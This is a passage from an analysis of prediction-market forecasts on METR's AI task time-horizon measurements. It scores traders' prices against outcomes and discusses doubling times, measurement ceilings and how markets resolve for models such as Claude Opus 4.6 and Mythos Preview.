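A further change in METR's method could also have lowered the answer. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a METR note of 20 March, discusses an adjustment that might reduce the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, although any reduction from zero to 60% could not be ruled out. A 30% cut would have left Opus 4.6 at 8.4 hours, still just inside its bucket. Capping task lengths at eight hours would have lowered the horizons by 10% to 15%. METR's update log lists no further correction before the deadline.

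METR added GPT-5.4 on 10 April and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 15 April, but neither beat Opus 4.6. It published nothing for Grok 4.20. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also still unmeasured in April, but it was unlikely to matter, since traders in Manifold's *Claude Sonnet 4.6 METR 50% time horizon* gave a 61% chance to 8 to 11 hours and only 4% to more than 13. Claude Mythos Preview reached 16 hours, but it came out in April and METR published its figure on 8 May, so it missed both deadlines. The highest eligible horizon on 30 April was therefore 11h59m, which makes 8 to 16 hours the correct answer under You's rules.

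### Scoring the early prices

The earlier prices gave the correct bucket a 13% chance. A simple way to score them is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened:

$$\ln(0.13) = -2.04$$

A perfect forecast scores zero, and worse forecasts score lower. An uninformed forecast giving each of the six buckets an equal chance would have scored −1.79, which is better than the market's score.

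The Brier score also takes account of the probabilities given to the wrong answers. It adds up the squared differences between each probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for the correct bucket and 0 for the others. Lower is better. For the early prices it is

$$0.004^2 + 0.006^2 + 0.25^2 + 0.57^2 + (0.13-1)^2 + 0.04^2 = 1.15$$

An even spread over six buckets scores 0.83, so the market loses on this measure too.

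Unlike these two scores, the ranked probability score takes into account how close a wrong answer was, by comparing the forecast with the outcome at each bucket edge. For example, traders gave an 83% chance to a result below 8 hours, but the result was above 8 hours, which adds 0.83² to the score. They gave a 96% chance to a result below 16 hours and were right, which adds only 0.04².

| Forecast | Log score (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Ranked score (lower is better) |
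|---|---|---|---|
| Early market prices | −2.04 | 1.15 | 0.76 |
| Even spread over all six buckets | −1.79 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Even spread over the four buckets from 4 hours up | −1.39 | 0.75 | 0.38 |

The market does better than an even spread over all six buckets on the ranked score, but that is an easy test because METR's result for Opus 4.5 had already ruled out the two lowest buckets. The market does worse than an even spread over the other four on all three scores.

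One result cannot show that the traders were badly calibrated, since events with a 13% chance happen about one time in eight. Still, 57% was a high probability to put on 6 to 8 hours. That range spans only 0.4 doublings, while the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 alone, from 1h50m to 21h08m, spans about 3.5 doublings.

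## Forecasts for August and the end of 2026

METR could still give a point estimate of the time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, the model that decided the February question. The questions with later deadlines depended on stronger models, and in May 2026 METR could give only a lower bound for the strongest model it had tested.

### The August prices

The table gives prices for Josh You's August question, taken from copies of its Manifold page saved on four dates. The prices may be slightly older than the copies. The medians are calculated with probability spread evenly within each bucket on a logarithmic scale.

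| Bucket | 13 Sep 2025 | 14 Oct 2025 | 16 Dec 2025 | 7 Feb 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6 hours | 18% | 16% | 16% | 4% |
| 6 to 8 hours | 12% | 19% | 28% | 8% |
| 8 to 12 hours | 22% | 27% | 25% | 32% |
| 12 to 16 hours | 17% | 17% | 17% | 36% |
| 16 to 24 hours | 19% | 13% | 11% | 16% |
| 24 hours or more | 11% | 9% | 4% | 5% |
| **12 hours or more** | 47% | 39% | 32% | 57% |
| Median | 11.5 hours | 10 hours | 9 hours | 12.5 hours |
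| Traders | 13 | 17 | 26 | 32 |

In September, Manifold prices were close to evenly spread. Reaching 12 hours from GPT-5's 2h17m required a doubling time of 5.3 months, which traders thought about as likely as not. Over the next month METR added only Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did not set a record. By mid-October, Manifold's probability of 12 hours or more had fallen to 39%, though the market had 17 traders, so a few bets could account for the drop.

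GPT-5.1-Codex-Max set a record time horizon of 2h42m in November, only 18% longer than GPT-5's three and a half months earlier. From there, the horizon would have to double every 4.4 months to reach 12 hours by the end of August. By mid-December, the chance of that on Manifold had fallen to 32%, and 6 to 8 hours had become the most likely range. The market was still thin. Two copies saved on 16 December differ by only Ṁ65 in trading volume but by two points in the price of the 8 to 12 hour bucket.

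Three days later METR published an estimate of 4h49m for Claude Opus 4.5, so a doubling every seven months would now be enough to reach 12 hours in time. At the end of January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the estimate to 5h20m, and a doubling every eight months or slightly less became sufficient. The chance of 12 hours or more rose to 57%. In the February prices, traders still gave a 4% chance to a result below six hours, so those prices probably date from before 4 February, when METR reported 6h34m for GPT-5.2.

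Even then, traders were betting on a slowdown. METR had just estimated that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes in late November would grow to about 23 hours by the end of August. Traders gave the range containing that figure a 16% chance.

### Forecasts for the end of the year

Bayesian's threshold question had 30 traders on Manifold by 1 February 2026. They gave a 71% chance to a horizon above 16 hours, 53% to one above 20, 45% to one above 21 and 23% to one above 32. The median was therefore about 20.4 hours. Opus 4.5 had come out 13.2 months before the deadline, so its 4h49m would have had to double every

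$$\frac{13.2}{\log_2(20.4/4.82)} \approx 6.3 \text{ months}$$

Starting from 5h20m gives a doubling time of 6.8 months, close to METR's figure of 196 days (6.4 months) since 2019. At the faster rate since 2023, the time horizon would have reached about 45 hours by the end of 2026, and traders gave only a 9% chance of exceeding that.

One trader, who remembered a doubling time of seven months, had thought the prices looked high. Bayesian answered that the doubling time had been closer to 4.5 to 5 months. At that pace, the time horizon would reach 17 to 21 hours by the end of 2026 starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the record holder before METR measured Opus 4.5, or 30 to 37 hours starting from Opus 4.5. A forecast of 20 hours was therefore roughly on trend before METR published the Opus 4.5 measurement and well below trend afterward.

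By mid-December Nikola, a METR employee, had polled colleagues on the same quantity. Twelve people gave an average probability of 68% that the horizon would exceed 16 hours, and ten gave an average of 29% that it would exceed 32 hours, both on the condition that METR still reported something like its current measure. About half the respondents were technical researchers, and Nikola thought the group might expect slightly faster progress than METR staff as a whole. A LessWrong reader inferred a median a little above 20 hours and asked whether that was "way above-trend". It was, compared with the 2h42m then on the chart, but METR published the Opus 4.5 result within days or weeks of the poll, and some respondents may already have seen early data.

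Cotra made her forecast on 14 January. She estimated that the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and raised her median to 24 hours because recent progress might be faster. The table compares the three forecasts, with Cotra's two probabilities interpolated from her percentiles.

| Forecast | Above 16 hours | Above 32 hours | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR staff, by mid-December 2025 | 68% | 29% | about 22 hours |
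| Cotra, 14 January 2026 | about 76% | about 32% | 24 hours (20th to 80th percentile: 15 to 40) |
| Manifold, by 1 February 2026 | 71% | 23% | about 20 hours |

The similarity between the forecasts is weak evidence that any of them was right, because the forecasters were looking at the same chart and the traders could see the staff poll in their market's comments.

Cotra dropped her January forecast on 5 March, after the result for Opus 4.6. She no longer found it plausible that AI agents would fail at half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress, and guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by December. Later in the year, in *Hurtling through 2026*, she again called the January forecast clearly too conservative. METR's November figure of about a work week, or 40 hours, is at the 80th percentile of the January forecast and less than half of her March guess. The comparison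 with the March guess is not quite fair to her, because that guess was about tasks like those in TH1.1 and was conditional on someone being able to measure the horizon.

### What a ceiling does to a bet

The METR staff estimated about a 40% chance that their question would prove ambiguous. Nikola explained that METR had too few tasks longer than eight hours. It was working on several remedies, but if they all failed, it might not trust its results enough to publish a number.

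How much that matters to a trader depends on the rules. If a question resolves N/A when METR stops reporting, traders get their stakes back, so they need to consider only the cases in which a number appears. Bayesian's question has no such clause. If METR publishes nothing new, the old record stands and every level above it resolves NO. The chance of a YES is then roughly

$$P(\text{METR reports a number}) \times P(\text{the number exceeds the level, if reported})$$

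Taken at face value, the poll implies a 41% chance (0.6 × 68%) of "more than 16 hours" and a 17% chance (0.6 × 29%) of "more than 32 hours". Traders put these at 71% and 23%. They must have thought a usable number more likely than METR's staff did, expected longer horizons, or overlooked the difference. One trader hesitated over a large order from Bayesian because the result "might depend on the methodology announced by METR for those longer tasks", but then took Ṁ1,500 of it "just for kicks".

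A saturated test can also produce a time horizon estimate that is far too long. On Manifold, the trader bens asked what would happen if the last measurement of 2026 came out at 2,150 hours. METR avoided that problem by reporting a lower bound, which settles forecasts for every level below it but not for those above it.

Cotra also questioned whether time horizons would still distinguish strong models from stronger ones once they became very long. Several people can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test, but they can divide a month-long software project fairly well. If long projects generally divide this well, an agent that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might also complete much longer projects by splitting them into parts. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might take two months.

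### Claude Mythos Preview and the August answer

METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview during a limited window in March 2026. METR estimated that the model had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. That interval overlaps four of the six August buckets.

In the LessWrong thread *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, one participant tried to estimate the model's time horizon from its score of 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems. The estimate was about 68 hours, 5.7 times the horizon of Opus 4.6, which would mean a doubling time of 24 days. The participant had little confidence in it because some problems in the benchmark are impossible to pass, and without knowing how many, "the derived time horizons could really be anything".

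The August question counts only models "released" by 31 August, and it is debatable whether Mythos Preview qualifies. Anthropic announced it on 7 April but restricted access to it. A commenter in the LessWrong thread called it "sort of released", if the system card counts. METR, however, lists it on a page for "public frontier language models" and says that it publishes a horizon once a model is public. Anthropic released a successor, Claude Mythos 5, in June, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) records. That would have removed the doubt, but METR did not add a horizon for it to the TH1.1 chart.

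If Mythos Preview counts, either of the top two buckets is possible, but 16 to 24 hours is the natural answer because 16 hours is the only figure METR gave. If it does not count, the record is Opus 4.6's 11h59m and the answer is 8 to 12 hours. The 12 to 16 hour bucket, the favourite in February, loses on either reading. The case for N/A is weaker because METR still had a headline chart when the buffer ended on 31 October.

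### The end-of-year levels after TH2

Bayesian's question covers "any AI system", so its resolution doesn't depend on whether Mythos Preview counts as released. The table shows the market's probability for each level on 1 February and how far METR's figures settle the outcome.

| Level | Price on 1 February | Position on 6 December |
|---|---|---|
| More than 6, 8 and 10 hours | 98%, 95%, 92% | Passed by Opus 4.6 |
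| More than 12 and 14 hours | 86%, 79% | Passed by Mythos Preview |
| More than 16 hours | 71% | Passed if TH2 counts; "at least 16" falls just short |
| More than 18, 19, 20, 21, 22 and 24 hours | 65% down to 34% | Passed if TH2 counts |
| More than 30, 32 and 36 hours | 27%, 23%, 18% | Probably passed if TH2 counts |
| More than 40 hours | 14% | Depends on METR's exact figure |
| More than 45 and 50 hours | 9%, 5% | Probably need a longer measurement by 31 December |

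Everything from 16 hours up depends on TH2, which counts under a plain reading of the rules. The November figure is harder to apply because the "about a work week" that Faisal reports could also mean 36 or 44 hours.

A revision of TH2's human times could affect several levels at once. ErnestScribbler calculated a factor of 2.3 for a systematic error in such times. Applied to 40 hours, that factor gives a range of 17 to 92 hours, which contains 12 of Bayesian's 18 levels. Such an error would affect the bets only if METR corrected it before the question resolved.

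### Three hours at 80%

The Manifold copy of the ACX question stood at 79% on 25 March, with 68 traders. An automated account had earlier called 59% reasonable, arguing that an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 30 steps in a row only 74% of the time. That calculation assumes the agent never recovers from a mistake, though the account also expected agents to get better at correcting their mistakes. A human trader thought that Anthropic's models were improving fast on the 80% measure, but that a trend line drawn from o3 or GPT-5 would end the year slightly under three hours.

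By 19 April the probability on Manifold was 86%. In the meantime, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, and METR had added GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, neither of which set a new record for the 50% time horizon.

Mythos Preview probably met the condition in May. gentic.news' *Superforecasters Predicted 3-4h AI Task Horizons by Year-End* puts the model's 80% horizon at three to four hours. According to the article, superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) had predicted only weeks earlier that this level would be reached at the end of the year. The article is a poor source. It is AI-generated and based on a social media post, and it dates the result to late May, although METR had added the model on May 8.

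The arithmetic supports it, though. At GPT-5's original ratio of 50% to 80% horizons, Mythos Preview's 50% horizon of 16 hours would correspond to an 80% horizon of 2.9 hours. The gap between the two horizons has been narrower since METR's March correction, which would raise that estimate above three hours.

By November, a No resolution was unlikely. Faisal gives the companies' internal 80% horizons as about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Naam's extrapolations from METR's chart were more than 30 times as long, or about five hours or more. The question requires an estimate by METR itself, so an extrapolation cannot settle it, but a published 80% figure for any of the leading models very likely would. The short description does not mention a change of tasks. The Manifold trader who had bet on N/A was right that 50% horizons would soon exceed what TH1.1 could measure, but that alone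 would not cancel a question about 80% horizons.

### The doubling time

The doubling-time question drew more interest, with 63 traders and Ṁ41,000 of trading by 8 March. Before the AI Digest survey closed in January, the trader jim offered to buy "under 3 months" at 7%. Jim estimated 2.86 months, arguing that doubling times were visibly shrinking and that anyone who expected them to stay the same had not thought hard enough. Bayesian took the other side with Ṁ12,000, noting that four doublings in a year would mean a time horizon of roughly 80 hours.

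At about the same time, Bayesian's other question stood at only 5% for a horizon above 50 hours, a much easier target than 80. The trader bh called the mismatch an "arbitrage opportunity", meaning that someone could profit by betting on both questions.

After the Opus 4.6 result, the probability of "under 3 months" rose to 18%. The next three buckets, up to 4.5 months, were at 18%, 17% and 17%, and the median was 3.9 months. METR's November figure was 3.6 months, which falls in the 3.5–4 month bucket.

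The survey fits its own line, and Eli Lifland must first rule on whether TH2 counts as a successor, so METR's figure does not decide the question. Comparing models that METR has run on both task sets would be a good test of whether the two scales agree. If Opus 4.6 again comes out near 12 hours, they agree at least in that range.

The choice may make little difference. bh calculated a doubling time of 3.7 months from the records up to Opus 4.6. A least-squares line through six TH1.1 records, from o3 in April 2025 to Mythos Preview a year later, gives 3.9 months if Mythos Preview counts as exactly 16 hours and 3.5 if it counts as 24. All of these fall in the bucket that traders had priced at 17%, though some only narrowly. A 10% change in either direction, the upper limit in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, would move METR's 3.6 months to about 3.2 or 4, and the lower figure falls in the bucket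 below. A very long horizon published in the last weeks of December could also move the result into that bucket, since the latest record strongly affects the slope.
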